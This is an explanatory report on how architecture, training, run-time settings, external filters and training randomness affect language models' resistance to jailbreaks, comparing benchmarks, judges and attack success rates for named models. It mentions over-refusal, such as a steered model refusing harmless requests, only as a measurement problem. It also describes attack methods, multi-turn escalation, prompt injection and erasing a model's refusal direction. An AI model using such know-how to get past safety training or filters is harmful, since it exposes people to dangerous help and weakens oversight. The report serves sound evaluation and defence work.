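# How model architecture affects the robustness of safety behaviour under adversarial pressure

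## What counts as architecture, and what counts as adversarial pressure?

A large language model is a neural network that generates text, usually by predicting it one small piece at a time. Companies that offer these models as chat assistants give them safety training, which teaches them to refuse harmful requests, such as for help with a weapon or a fraud, and to answer harmless ones. Some people try to get past the refusals by rewording prompts, arguing with the model, drawing out the conversation, or altering the model itself. The refusals are far easier to get past in some models than in others.

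A model's architecture is the structure of the computation it performs, as distinct from the data and training that set its weights, the billions of numbers used in that computation. Two models with different architectures nearly always differ in many other ways, so it is hard to tell whether architecture explains a difference in their robustness.

### How a dense transformer writes

Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, and most chat models still use some version of it. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a long list of numbers for each one, its embedding. That list is the starting value of the token's residual stream, a running total to which the network's layers go on adding. A large model has many layers (GPT-3 had 96), and each layer makes two additions. In the notation that Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024)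 use in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, where $x_i^{(l)}$ is the stream of token $i$ on entry to layer $l$:

$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}(x_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)})$$

The first addition comes from attention, which weights the streams of tokens 1 to $i$ by how well each matches a query computed from token $i$'s stream, then copies information from them into that stream. The second comes from a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on token $i$ alone. Attention is therefore the only route by which one token can affect how the network processes another. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself and that every layer reads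 from and writes to.

After the last layer, a final matrix turns the last token's stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The serving software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. The model cannot delete earlier tokens, so if it has begun to comply with a request, it can stop complying only in the text that follows. "Dense" means that every weight in every layer takes part in processing every token.

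Other designs change parts of this. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single MLP in a layer with many, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. A looped model runs the same block of layers several times, and changing the number of repeats adjusts the amount of computation. A diffusion language model starts from masked or noisy text and fills in many positions over a series of passes. A state-space model has no attention and carries information forward in a running state that it updates at each token. One example is Falcon-Mamba, which Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) examine in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*. A hybrid model, such as Zamba2, mixes attention with state-space layers. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, are often grouped with these designs, although most of them are ordinary transformers with different training.

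### How a model learns to refuse

Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) published the data and checkpoints (saved sets of weights) for every stage of training. The longest stage by far is pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next token over up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text. Two shorter stages follow. The first uses 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen code, mathematics and general knowledge, and the second extends the length of text the model can handle. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and has had no dedicated training in refusal.

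Supervised fine-tuning comes next. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines it as training with the same next-token objective on pairs of prompts and responses. In some pairs, the prompt is a harmful request and the response is a refusal, so the model learns to produce a refusal after such a request. These pairs are a small part of the data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces the Olmo 3 mixture, in which CoCoNot, one of the safety datasets, supplies 10,957 of about 2.1 million fine-tuning examples.

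Preference training then uses comparisons between responses. In direct preference optimization (DPO), the usual method for open models, each example pairs a chosen and a rejected response to the same prompt, and training makes the chosen one more likely relative to the rejected one. To train refusal, *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) sampled three answers from the model to each harmful prompt and, where these included both a refusal and an unsafe answer, used the refusal as the chosen response. Many developers finish with reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics, and this stage need not include safety data.

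Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) followed refusal through these stages in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*. They gave harmful requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark to twelve checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 and used another model to judge whether each answer gave real help. The base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of the requests, though some of the other 61% were presumably rambling continuations, not refusals. The Instruct version, which answers directly, had an unsafe rate of 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning. DPO then raised the rate, and reinforcement learning lowered it only to 3.9%. The Think version, which reasons before answering, started from the same base model and ended at 7.6%. All twelve checkpoints have the same architecture, so training alone can change a model's unsafe rate by a factor of ten.

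What does the training leave behind in the network? Arditi and colleagues looked for it in 13 open chat models, from five families and with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model, averaged the residual stream over each set at a given layer and token position, and subtracted:

$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

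From these candidates, they picked the one that controlled refusal best and called it the refusal direction. When they added it to the activations, the models refused harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. When they erased the residual stream's component along this direction, the models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests. Since the intervention works both ways, the direction is more than a correlate of refusal. Arditi and colleagues still call their result an existence proof and leave open what the direction represents. It could stand for refusal, or for something like "harm" or "danger" that leads to refusal.

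*Minionese* (2026) summarises two refinements of the single-direction account. Wollschläger and colleagues found whole cones of directions, any of which can mediate refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal, so a model under attack may still represent a request as harmful while complying with it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed directions for eleven sets of prompts that call for different kinds of refusal, from hate speech to questions with missing information. Typical cosine similarities between the directions were 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Yet pushing the model along any of them had nearly the same effect, increasing refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. Erasing directions had less uniform effects,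 and with the safety direction gone, the models still refused about 30% to 50% of the prompts that were incomplete or beyond their abilities. The single direction therefore seems more useful for controlling refusal than as a full description of what the network computes. Its definition doesn't require attention, so researchers can look for it in other architectures.

### Five sources of difference

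The usual summary of a robustness test is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that a judge labels successful. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, write it as ASR(m, a, s), a function of the model, the attack and the state that earlier context has put the model in. For comparing architectures, the "m" is too coarse. It helps to write out what can vary while the attack stays fixed:

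ASR = f(architecture, training, run-time settings, surrounding safeguards, training run)

Training covers the pretraining data as well as the safety training, and Olmo 3 has already shown how much it can do.

Run-time settings are those the operator chooses when the model is in use: the system prompt (the application developer's standing instructions, placed before the user's text), the numerical precision, and the temperature (how much randomness enters the choice of each token). Park and colleagues kept the weights and the attack text fixed and changed only the system prompt, using five ordinary personality descriptions unrelated to safety. The success rate of one attack on Llama-2-7B rose from 2% to 58%. Another attack, on Llama-3.1-8B, fell from 54% to 2% under the most favourable description. Without an attack, the harmful requests failed under all five prompts, so the personalities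 alone did not switch off refusal. Temperature also matters, though less. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), the rate at which Llama 3.1 8B flipped between refusing and complying on repeated runs rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1.

A model may have further safeguards around it. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences, sorts defences by where they act: a filter on the input, the system prompt, fine-tuning, the choice of tokens during generation, and a filter on the output. Fine-tuning changes the weights and belongs with training. A protective system prompt is partly a setting and partly a safeguard. The filters are separate software, and testing a model through a company's public interface also tests them.

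The last source of variation is the randomness in each pretraining run, which starts from random weights and takes its data in a random order. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) found that changing only this randomness changes which jailbreaks work.

Suppose an evaluator sends the same 500 jailbreak prompts to two hypothetical models from different companies. Alder, a dense transformer, complies with 150 (30%), and Birch, a mixture-of-experts model, complies with 50 (10%). Birch's routing may make its refusals harder to overcome. Or its developer may have used ten times as many refusals in fine-tuning, its default system prompt may favour caution, or a filter may stop most of the prompts before they reach the model. The difference could also be due to chance in training, and a second training run of Birch from another seed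 might have complied with 25%. Any of these explanations could produce the same results. Sending 5,000 prompts instead would measure the 20-point gap more precisely but wouldn't show which explanation is right.

Some of these explanations are easy to check. Suppose the evaluator gets access to both models without filters, gives them the same system prompt and temperature, and finds 27% for Alder and 22% for Birch. Most of the gap has disappeared. The remaining five points could still come from training, chance or architecture. Separating these would require training new models that differ in only one factor, which is expensive. Ettinger and colleagues put the computing cost of one 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model at about $2.75 million. Even equal scores would not have shown that architecture has no effect, since a weaker design with better safety training can get the same score as a stronger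 design with worse training.

Most real comparisons between released models resemble the one between Alder and Birch. Latif and colleagues criticise the literature on reasoning models for the same problem, since the models compared can differ in data, scale, training objectives and serving settings at once.

### Kinds of pressure, kinds of access

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Xu and colleagues give a formal version. An attacker takes a harmful request $P$ and applies some transformation $T$ to it, and the attack succeeds if

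$$\mathrm{Judge}(M(T(P)),\, P) = \text{true}$$

where $M$ is the model. The judge compares the response with the original request, because the transformed prompt may hide what the attacker wants. This also rules out a hollow kind of success, in which the model answers the disguised prompt politely and gives no help with the real one. A universal jailbreak is a single reusable template that works on most harmful requests in a domain.

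Prompt injection overlaps with jailbreaking but is a different problem. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, defines it as an attack that exploits the way untrusted text is joined to a prompt written by someone with more authority, such as the application's designer. Language models receive instructions and data through one channel, so text that should only be data can act as an instruction. In direct injection, the attacker is the user. In indirect injection, the attacker plants text in a web page or document that the model will later read, and the user may be the victim. A model that resists jailbreaks well could still follow a planted instruction that looks harmless in itself.

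Persuasion uses ordinary rhetoric, such as an appeal to authority, a sympathetic reason, or a framing that makes the request look legitimate. Its wording can be natural, unlike the strings of odd characters that some automated attacks produce. Multi-turn pressure spreads the attempt over several messages that build on each other, so no single message has to look like the harmful request. In practice, attacks freely combine the categories, since a long conversation gives the attacker more chances to persuade.

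Attackers also differ in what they can see. A black-box attacker sends inputs and sees outputs, as any customer of a chat service can. A white-box attacker can read the weights and use them to calculate which changes to a prompt will make compliance more likely. A gray-box attacker has partial information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each token. Vassilev and colleagues treat the power to change the weights as a separate capability called model control, but anyone who downloads an open model can both read and change its weights. A prompt optimised on an open model sometimes works on a closed one, so attackers can sometimes use white-box methods against models whose weights they can't see. It is unclear how reliably such prompts transfer.

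Access affects which of the five sources an attacker has to contend with. Someone who runs a downloaded model can leave out the filters and choose the settings, so only architecture, training and the luck of the run still protect against attack. The effect of changing the settings can vary widely between models. Arditi and colleagues tested models from which they had removed the refusal direction. For Llama-2 7B, attack success was 22.6% with the developer's default system prompt and 79.9% without it. For Qwen 7B, it was 79.2% with the prompt and 74.8% without it. Llama was therefore much more robust than Qwen with the default prompts in place, but slightly less robust without them.

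## How is robustness measured, and why do tests rank models differently?

Most robustness tests report each model's attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that succeed. What counts as an attempt and as a success depends on the request, the attack, the number of tries and the judge that scores the responses. Changing any of these can reverse the ranking of two models, which seriously complicates comparisons between architectures.

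### One test from start to finish

Xu and colleagues ran a large test of the usual kind for their survey. Their prompt set was 200 harmful goals from a public collection called HarmBench. An attack method turned each goal into a jailbreak prompt, and the target model responded. GPT-4o scored each response for harmfulness from 1 to 10. A second model, LlamaGuard, also judged the responses, and people settled the cases where the two disagreed. A model's score under each attack was the percentage of attempts that succeeded. With 13 attacks and ten models, this gave 130 success rates.

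The success rate of a single attack may be a poor measure of a model's robustness. GPTFuzzer, which varies known jailbreak templates, succeeded 92.5% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1.0% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. CipherChat, which encodes the conversation, succeeded 9.5% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 42.5% on Claude, so the two attacks rank the models in opposite order. One plausible reason for GPT-3.5's low CipherChat rate is that a weaker model can't follow the cipher well enough to give harmful help. In that case, the low rate reflects a lack of ability rather than better safety training.

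The rates averaged 59.2% for GPT-3.5 and 23.2% for Claude across all 13 attacks, so Claude was more robust to this mix. A different mix would give a different average, and nobody knows the mix that real attackers use.

### The test suites from 2024

Later work builds on three test suites from 2024: HarmBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT. For HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues collected 510 harmful behaviours and standardised the prompts and the judge so that results from different papers would be comparable. JailbreakBench has 100 harmful behaviours in ten categories, plus 100 harmless requests on similar topics, which help to catch models that refuse too much. StrongREJECT focuses on the judge. Souly and colleagues argued that unreliable judges had inflated published success rates, partly by counting "empty" jailbreaks, in which the model stops refusing but gives no useful help. Their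 scorer therefore rates how specific and convincing an answer is.

In 2026, researchers still use HarmBench and JailbreakBench, mostly as sources of requests that they combine with newer attacks and judges. The requests have been public for over two years, so developers may have trained on them. Xu and colleagues tried to measure how much this matters by fine-tuning two older models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, on HarmBench. Average attack success fell by 27.9 points, to 32.1%. Average attack success for two newer models, o1-mini and Claude 3.7, was 19.8%.

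Xu and colleagues conclude that recent gains come mainly from better safety work and not from exposure to the benchmark. This seems too strong, because by their own figures exposure alone closed more than two thirds of the gap between the old models and the new ones. Results on a fresh set of goals that had little overlap with HarmBench support their view better. On these goals, the new models kept most of their lead over the original old ones (36.0 points, compared with 40.2 on HarmBench). The fine-tuned models improved on the fresh goals too, by 26.1 points, so they had learned more than a list of requests to refuse.

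These averages hide at least one odd case. Two of the attacks never succeeded against Qwen2.5-Max on the HarmBench goals, but they succeeded 74% and 66% of the time on the fresh goals. An attack success rate of zero on a well-known benchmark therefore may not mean that a model is robust.

The choice of test suite generally seems to matter less than the choice of attack. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) ran the same attacks with the same judge on both HarmBench and JailbreakBench. The models ranked in nearly the same order on both suites, with a rank correlation of at least 0.91 on every measure, where 1 would mean identical orders.

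### What a hundred tries can do

Most attackers can try more than once. If each try succeeds with probability $p$, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ tries is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once ($1 - 0.98^{100}$). Halving the per-attempt rate to 1% only lowers this to 63%. A model with a seemingly negligible per-attempt rate may therefore offer little protection against an attacker who keeps trying.

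The calculation assumes that tries are independent, which is often false. Suppose two models both have an ASR of 2% over 100 harmful requests. On the first, every request has a 2% chance of success on every try. On the second, two of the requests always succeed and the other 98 never do. After 100 tries at each request, the attacker will have succeeded with about 87 requests on the first model and still only two on the second. Real models fall somewhere in between. Whenever some requests are easier than others, using the average rate in the formula overstates how many requests will succeed after repeated tries.

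Attacks also differ in how much repeated attempts help. Xu and colleagues generated ten prompts for each of 12 questions and checked how consistent the outcomes were. For an attack called LLM-Adaptive, all ten outcomes were the same on 11 of the 12 questions, so trying again would have added almost nothing. For ReNeLLM, the outcomes had an average standard deviation of 0.44, close to the maximum of 0.5 for a coin flip, so another try is often worthwhile.

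Repeated attempts can also succeed more often than they would if they were independent. PAIR is an automated attack in which a second language model rewrites the prompt after seeing the target's reply. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) ran it against Mistral-7B in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*. With its strongest template, it succeeded on 24% of requests with one round, 47% with two and 69% with three. Independent attempts with a 24% success rate would have reached only 42% with two rounds and 56% with three, so seeing the target's earlier replies presumably helped the second model write better prompts.

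When attack prompts are copied from one model to another, repeated attempts tend to stop helping early. Ehghaghi and colleagues optimised attack text on a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and sent it to Qwen3-8B. Success rose quickly at first, then levelled off at 15% because it was limited by how well the copied text suited the new target. Evaluators can't reliably infer the effect of repeated attempts from a single-try score, so they have to run those attempts.

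### Alternatives to a single rate

One alternative is to measure how much an attack changes a model's behaviour. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, do this in a draft benchmark for MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks. They send 1,200 plain requests from 12 hazard categories to a model, and a judge labels each response as violating or non-violating. Then an attack generator turns each request into several jailbreak prompts, and the same judge labels the new responses. The resilience gap is

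$$\text{gap} = \text{safe-response rate without attack} - \text{safe-response rate under attack}$$

A model that gives safe responses 80% of the time normally and 60% under attack has a gap of 20 points. MLCommons reported that across 39 text models, the safety score fell by 19.81% on average under attack, and 35 of the 39 received a lower grade.

The gap between a model's safety rates with and without an attack separates two problems that attack success rate (ASR) combines. Some models answer harmful requests without any jailbreak, while others refuse them until someone applies pressure. But the gap is misleading on its own. A model that drops from 55% safe to 50% has a gap of five points, and one that drops from 98% to 80% has a gap of 18, although the second is much safer in both conditions. The gap also understates how many attacks succeed, because some attack prompts confuse a model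 into giving a safe response where it previously gave a harmful one. Goel and colleagues therefore propose counting the changes in both directions.

So far the benchmark can't show how named models compare, because it covers only open-weight models and reports their results anonymously. MLCommons planned a full version for the first quarter of 2026, but in June its website still listed version 0.5 as a draft. In the meantime, MLCommons (2026) introduced a method for classifying attacks, explaining that testers have relied on informal collections of jailbreaks, so different organisations have in effect been running different tests.

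Ehghaghi and colleagues instead measure how much computation an attack needs. They count floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps, including those used by the target, the judge and any model that helps the attacker. A risk-compute curve then plots the share of requests that have succeeded against the average computation used per request. One useful summary is the amount of computation at which half the requests have succeeded.

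Their most instructive comparison is between Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, a version with extra reinforcement learning for safety. The table gives each attack's success rate on HarmBench after ten steps.

| Attack | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-SafeRL |
|---|---:|---:|
| GCG, which uses the model's weights to optimise odd-looking text | 36% | 67% |
| PAIR, which rewrites the prompt in ordinary language | 98% | 75% |
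| JailBroken, which tries ready-made templates | 86% | 83% |

The safety training made the model more robust against PAIR but considerably less robust against GCG. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which consisted of natural-language attacks and so didn't prepare the model for GCG's strings. Even against PAIR, the original model was more robust when the attack used little computation, and SafeRL overtook it only as the attack went on. The two models share an architecture and most of their training, but which one ranks higher depends on both the type of attack and its compute budget.

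Measuring robustness by the computation an attack uses favours models that take more computation to run. In the Qwen2.5 family, GCG needed 20 times as much computation to reach 50% success on the 7-billion-parameter model as on the half-billion one. Much of that increase comes from size alone, because every step of GCG runs the target model many times, and a model about 15 times as large takes about 15 times as much computation to run. The larger model did also resist more of the attempts, with success after ten steps falling from 99% to 73%. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights for each token, so it would appear less robust on this measure than a dense model of equal total size, even if both resisted exactly the same prompts. Some evaluators instead measure the cost of an attack in money. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI,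 reports that this cost varies more than a hundredfold across four leading models.

Another weakness of a single ASR is that most attacks have settings, and papers often report only the best one. Maple and colleagues suggest two extra figures. The variant sensitivity measure (VSM) is the distance between the best setting and the average one, as a fraction of the best:

$$\mathrm{VSM} = \frac{\text{best ASR} - \text{mean ASR}}{\text{best ASR}}$$

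A value near 0 means the published number is typical, and a value near 1 means it comes from an unusually effective setting. Union coverage is the share of requests that succeed under at least one setting.

One study tried 36 settings of an attack that teaches the model a code. On Mistral-7B, the best setting succeeded on 81% of requests and the average one on about 16%, for a VSM of 0.80, but all 100 requests succeeded under at least one setting. On Llama-3.1-8B, the best setting succeeded on only 17% of requests, while 43% succeeded under at least one setting. Reporting only the best setting would therefore understate Llama's exposure by more than half.

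The union can also be used to check whether attacks succeed independently. Three PAIR templates succeeded on 53%, 55% and 69% of requests against Mistral-7B. If their successes had been independent, at least one template would have worked on about 93% of requests. The actual figure was 88%, so the successes overlapped somewhat more than independent ones would, but the templates still reached many different requests. Union coverage can only grow as testers add settings, so it is a fair comparison between two models only if both were tested with the same settings.

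### Prompts made for another model

Many tests reuse prompts that someone developed on a different model. Xu and colleagues measured what the prompts lose on the way. They created them on four source models and sent them to three others. If $\alpha$ is the success rate on the source and $\eta$ the rate on the target, the transfer ratio is

$$\gamma = \frac{\eta}{\alpha}$$

LLM-Adaptive had the highest average success on the new targets, 43.4%, but its ratio was only 0.46. PAP, which relies on persuasion, succeeded 35.8% of the time and had a ratio of 0.90. CipherChat hardly transferred, with 3.7% success and a ratio of 0.14. PAIR and two other attacks had average ratios above 1, meaning that their prompts succeeded more often on the new target than on the model they were made for. Xu and colleagues suspect that the source model was better protected in these cases, so prompts that failed against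 it could still work on a weaker target.

A fixed set of prompts thus partly tests how much a model resembles the models that the prompts came from, which could seriously distort a comparison of architectures. If testers developed their prompts on dense transformers, a state-space or diffusion model might score well only because the prompts don't suit it, and attackers who tailored their prompts to it might do much better. Xu and colleagues can't say how large this effect is, since all three of their targets are dense transformers. When prompts transfer poorly between models, architecture isn't necessarily responsible, because even repeated training runs of one model differ in which jailbreaks work.

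### Cisco's test of 15 closed models

Rankings can change even more when the attacker can hold a conversation with the model. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a Cisco study, tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI with single-turn and multi-turn attacks. In the single-turn test, each model received 2,006 prompts, or 30,090 in total. The multi-turn test used 6,986 attacks across 1,456 conversations, in which the attacker could react to refusals, adopt a role or escalate gradually.

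Single-turn success ranged from 2.19% to 64.91%, and multi-turn success from 7.89% to 88.30%. The table lists nine of the models in order of multi-turn rate.

| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR | Change in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
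| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | +18.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |

Gemini 3 Pro and Nova Lite ranked in opposite orders on single prompts and in conversations. The attack success rate against Gemini was about 45 points lower than against Nova Lite on single prompts, but about 44 points higher in conversations. Nova 2 Lite had the lowest multi-turn rate of all 15 models, although it failed on a third of the single prompts. Someone choosing a model from the single-turn results alone would badly misjudge some of these comparisons.

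Conversation itself may not have caused the changes. The two tests used different prompts, and Cisco's team had chosen some of them because they were known to work. The single-turn failures were also concentrated in a few techniques. Impersonation prompts succeeded 37.50% of the time across all the models, more than any other group. The Nova models may have been especially vulnerable to some of the single-turn prompts, in which case their improvement would be weak evidence about the effect of conversation. Testing the same requests in both formats would help separate these explanations.

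The smaller differences are also uncertain. The multi-turn test made about 466 attacks on each model. For GPT-5.4, the usual formula for a 95% margin of error,

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

gives about 4 points in either direction. But there were nearly five attacks per conversation, and attacks in one conversation are unlikely to be independent, so the real margin is probably wider. Eight of the 15 models had multi-turn rates between 7.89% and 16.20%, and their exact order shouldn't carry much weight. Shifts of 30 to 55 points are far too large for this kind of error to explain.

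Conley and Chang also broke the multi-turn results down by strategy. The average attack success rate across models ranged only from 20.04% for gradual escalation to 29.89% for role-play, but within each of the five strategies, the most and least exposed models were between 79.51 and 89.25 points apart. They therefore recommend publishing results for every strategy. This is sensible, but the gaps between models support it less than they appear to. The overall multi-turn rates already differ by up to 80.41 points, and Grok with reasoning off was highly exposed under all five strategies. Wide gaps within each strategy would be expected if the models kept roughly the same order throughout.

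The comparison closest to a controlled experiment is between the two versions of Grok 4.1 Fast, which Conley and Chang describe as the same model with one setting changed. Turning reasoning on lowered the success rate of multi-turn attacks from 88.30% to 43.47%. If the versions are otherwise the same, a run-time setting made a bigger difference than the choice between most pairs of models in the study. Conley and Chang can't say why it helped, because outsiders don't know what else xAI changes when a customer selects reasoning.

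Cisco sells security products, including protection for AI applications, so it has a commercial interest in finding that models are unsafe without extra protection. That is a reason to want an independent replication, though it doesn't make the figures wrong. The tests left out the system prompts, content filters and other safeguards that a finished product may have, so a product built on Gemini 3 Pro could be much harder to attack than the 73% suggests.

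### When the judge is wrong

The figures so far depend on judges who make mistakes, sometimes a great many. Goel and colleagues tested five candidate judges on responses with known labels. The one they chose missed 17.1% of the harmful responses and wrongly flagged 29.7% of the safe ones. If $v$ is the true share of harmful responses, this judge will on average report

$$0.829\,v + 0.297\,(1-v) = 0.297 + 0.532\,v$$

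A model that never gave a harmful response would get an ASR of about 30%. If a jailbreak raised the true rate from 5% to 25% and the judge's error rates stayed the same, the reported rate would rise from 32% to 43%, an increase of 11 points instead of 20. MLCommons says the judge isn't accurate enough for high-stakes decisions, and it grades each model against a reference model to compensate for some of the noise.

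The rejected candidate judges would have reported very different rates of harmful responses. If 25% of the responses were harmful, one would have reported about 5% and another about 79%. A third would have reported almost exactly 25% while missing 38.6% of the harmful responses, because its false alarms happened to make up the difference. A judge can therefore agree with humans on the overall rate and still be unreliable.

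Xu and colleagues compared automated judges with human labels on 300 examples from JailbreakBench. A system in which several model agents discuss each response came within 0.34 points of the attack success rate based on human labels, and it also did very well on individual cases. A simple prompt asking a model whether the response was safe was off by 11.66 points. LlamaGuard, a model fine-tuned for this kind of task, was off by 8.33 points but ran 47 times faster than the multi-agent system. The difference between judges is larger than many of the differences that papers report between models.

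A judge's errors vary with the type of attack, so they can affect some models more than others. MLCommons warns that a judge's average score can hide poor performance on particular attack types. For instance, a judge that has trouble with encoded replies will misjudge models that can write them, but its scores for other models will be unaffected. Conley and Chang used the success labels already in Cisco's data without rechecking them, so there is no way to tell how much such errors affected their ranking.

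Incoherent output is a special case of the same problem. Xu and colleagues found that some judges put too much weight on surface cues, such as an opening "sure". A response that agrees at first and then turns into nonsense can therefore count as harmful help. A stricter judge will count the same response as safe, which is also misleading if the aim is to measure refusals, because the model didn't refuse. Evaluators can avoid both errors by putting incoherent text in a separate category and checking whether the model still answers ordinary questions properly under the same conditions. This matters most for unusual architectures and settings. A looped model that runs too few loops may write worse text in general, and a binary judge could mistake that for a change in safety.

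None of these measures captures over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. A model that refused everything would be useless, yet it would have an ASR of zero, perfect resilience and infinite cost to attack. Testers can detect over-refusal by adding harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, as JailbreakBench does, and reporting the share that the model refuses. Conley and Chang don't report this share, so Nova 2 Lite's multi-turn rate of 7.89% could come from recognising harmful conversations well, or from a tendency to refuse whenever a conversation becomes unusual.

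## How far apart are deployed models, and does capability explain it?

In July 2026 the research group FAR.AI attacked four companies' flagship models with the same set of jailbreaks. It found hundreds of reusable jailbreaks for each of two models and none for the other two. More capable models tend to be a little more robust, but capability accounts for only a small part of such gaps. A better-supported explanation is that some companies have invested more in protection against particular kinds of request, and much of that protection is software around the model.

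### FAR.AI's test of four flagship models

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, started from 67 jailbreak techniques. They took most from research papers, code repositories and online forums, then rewrote them because companies tend to patch prompts that circulate widely. Twenty-three can carry a harmful request on their own, and the others add something to it, such as an encoding or a scripted follow-up message. The team drew 1,000 of the more than 100 million valid combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to find their weaknesses) put together another 500.

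The targets were 360 harmful goals, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half were technical requests for information that is dangerous in itself, and half openly stated a harmful purpose. The test had three rounds because running every combination on every goal would have cost too much. Each combination first faced eight goals per domain. If it worked on at least half of them, it went on to 24 new goals, and if it worked on half of those too, it faced all 72. A combination that succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain.

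The table counts the combinations that were universal in at least one domain.

| Model | Random search (1,000 tried) | Expert-guided (500 tried) | Average cost per jailbreak, random search |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

The expert did far better than random search against the two weaker models. For Grok, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. The expert and random search did well in nearly the same domains (a rank correlation of 0.93), so the expert was mostly exploiting the same weaknesses more effectively. The expert found no universal jailbreak for Claude or GPT, and earlier testing had found none for their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

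The average cost is the money spent on testing a model divided by the number of jailbreaks found. Multiplying the average by that number gives a total of about $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini. Gemini's average is therefore higher partly because its test was more expensive, but mostly because fewer jailbreaks were found.

Grok's weaknesses also varied by domain. The expert-guided search found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3, the previous version, and none in Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, it found at least as many in Grok 4.5 as in Grok 4.3. FAR.AI's launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, says $58 was enough for an attack that extracted harmful information in every domain, but this is wrong for biology under the technical report's definition of a universal jailbreak.

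The zeros for biology may be partly due to the judge, which counted a response as a success only if three automated checks agreed. When Timm and colleagues compared its verdicts with human labels on 600 responses, it had wrongly flagged only 2.3% of the failures as successes but had missed 23.6% of the real successes. If those misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that really worked on 95% of requests would score about 73%, just below the 75% bar. In biology the judge missed a third of the successes, so even a perfect jailbreak would score about 67% on average. The misses can't have been spread evenly, because ten combinations cleared the bar for biology on Grok 4.3. But a zero in biology is still weaker evidence than a zero in cyber, where the judge missed 11.4% of the successes.

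The judge is less likely to explain the zeros for Claude and GPT. Human labellers read 200 randomly chosen responses from two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and found no successful jailbreaks after rechecking the disputed cases.

### Where the $14,200 comes from

For a model with no universal jailbreak, there is no number to divide the cost by. Timm and colleagues instead estimate a minimum cost, using a piece of statistics known as the rule of three. Suppose that a share $q$ of all combinations would work. The chance that $N$ random combinations all fail is

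$$(1-q)^N \approx e^{-qN}$$

This probability falls below 5% once $qN$ exceeds $-\ln 0.05$, which is about 3. After 1,000 failures, we can therefore be 95% confident that at most 3 combinations in 1,000 work. An attacker drawing at random would then need at least 333 tries on average to find one that works.

Multiplying by the cost of testing each combination gives about $14,200. This estimate applies to an attacker who uses FAR.AI's tools and draws from the same pool. Such an attacker's real cost could be far higher, and someone with a better method might pay less. Timm and colleagues report the same $14,200 for every model and domain without a success, including Grok 4.5 in biology, so the figure can't be used to rank those models.

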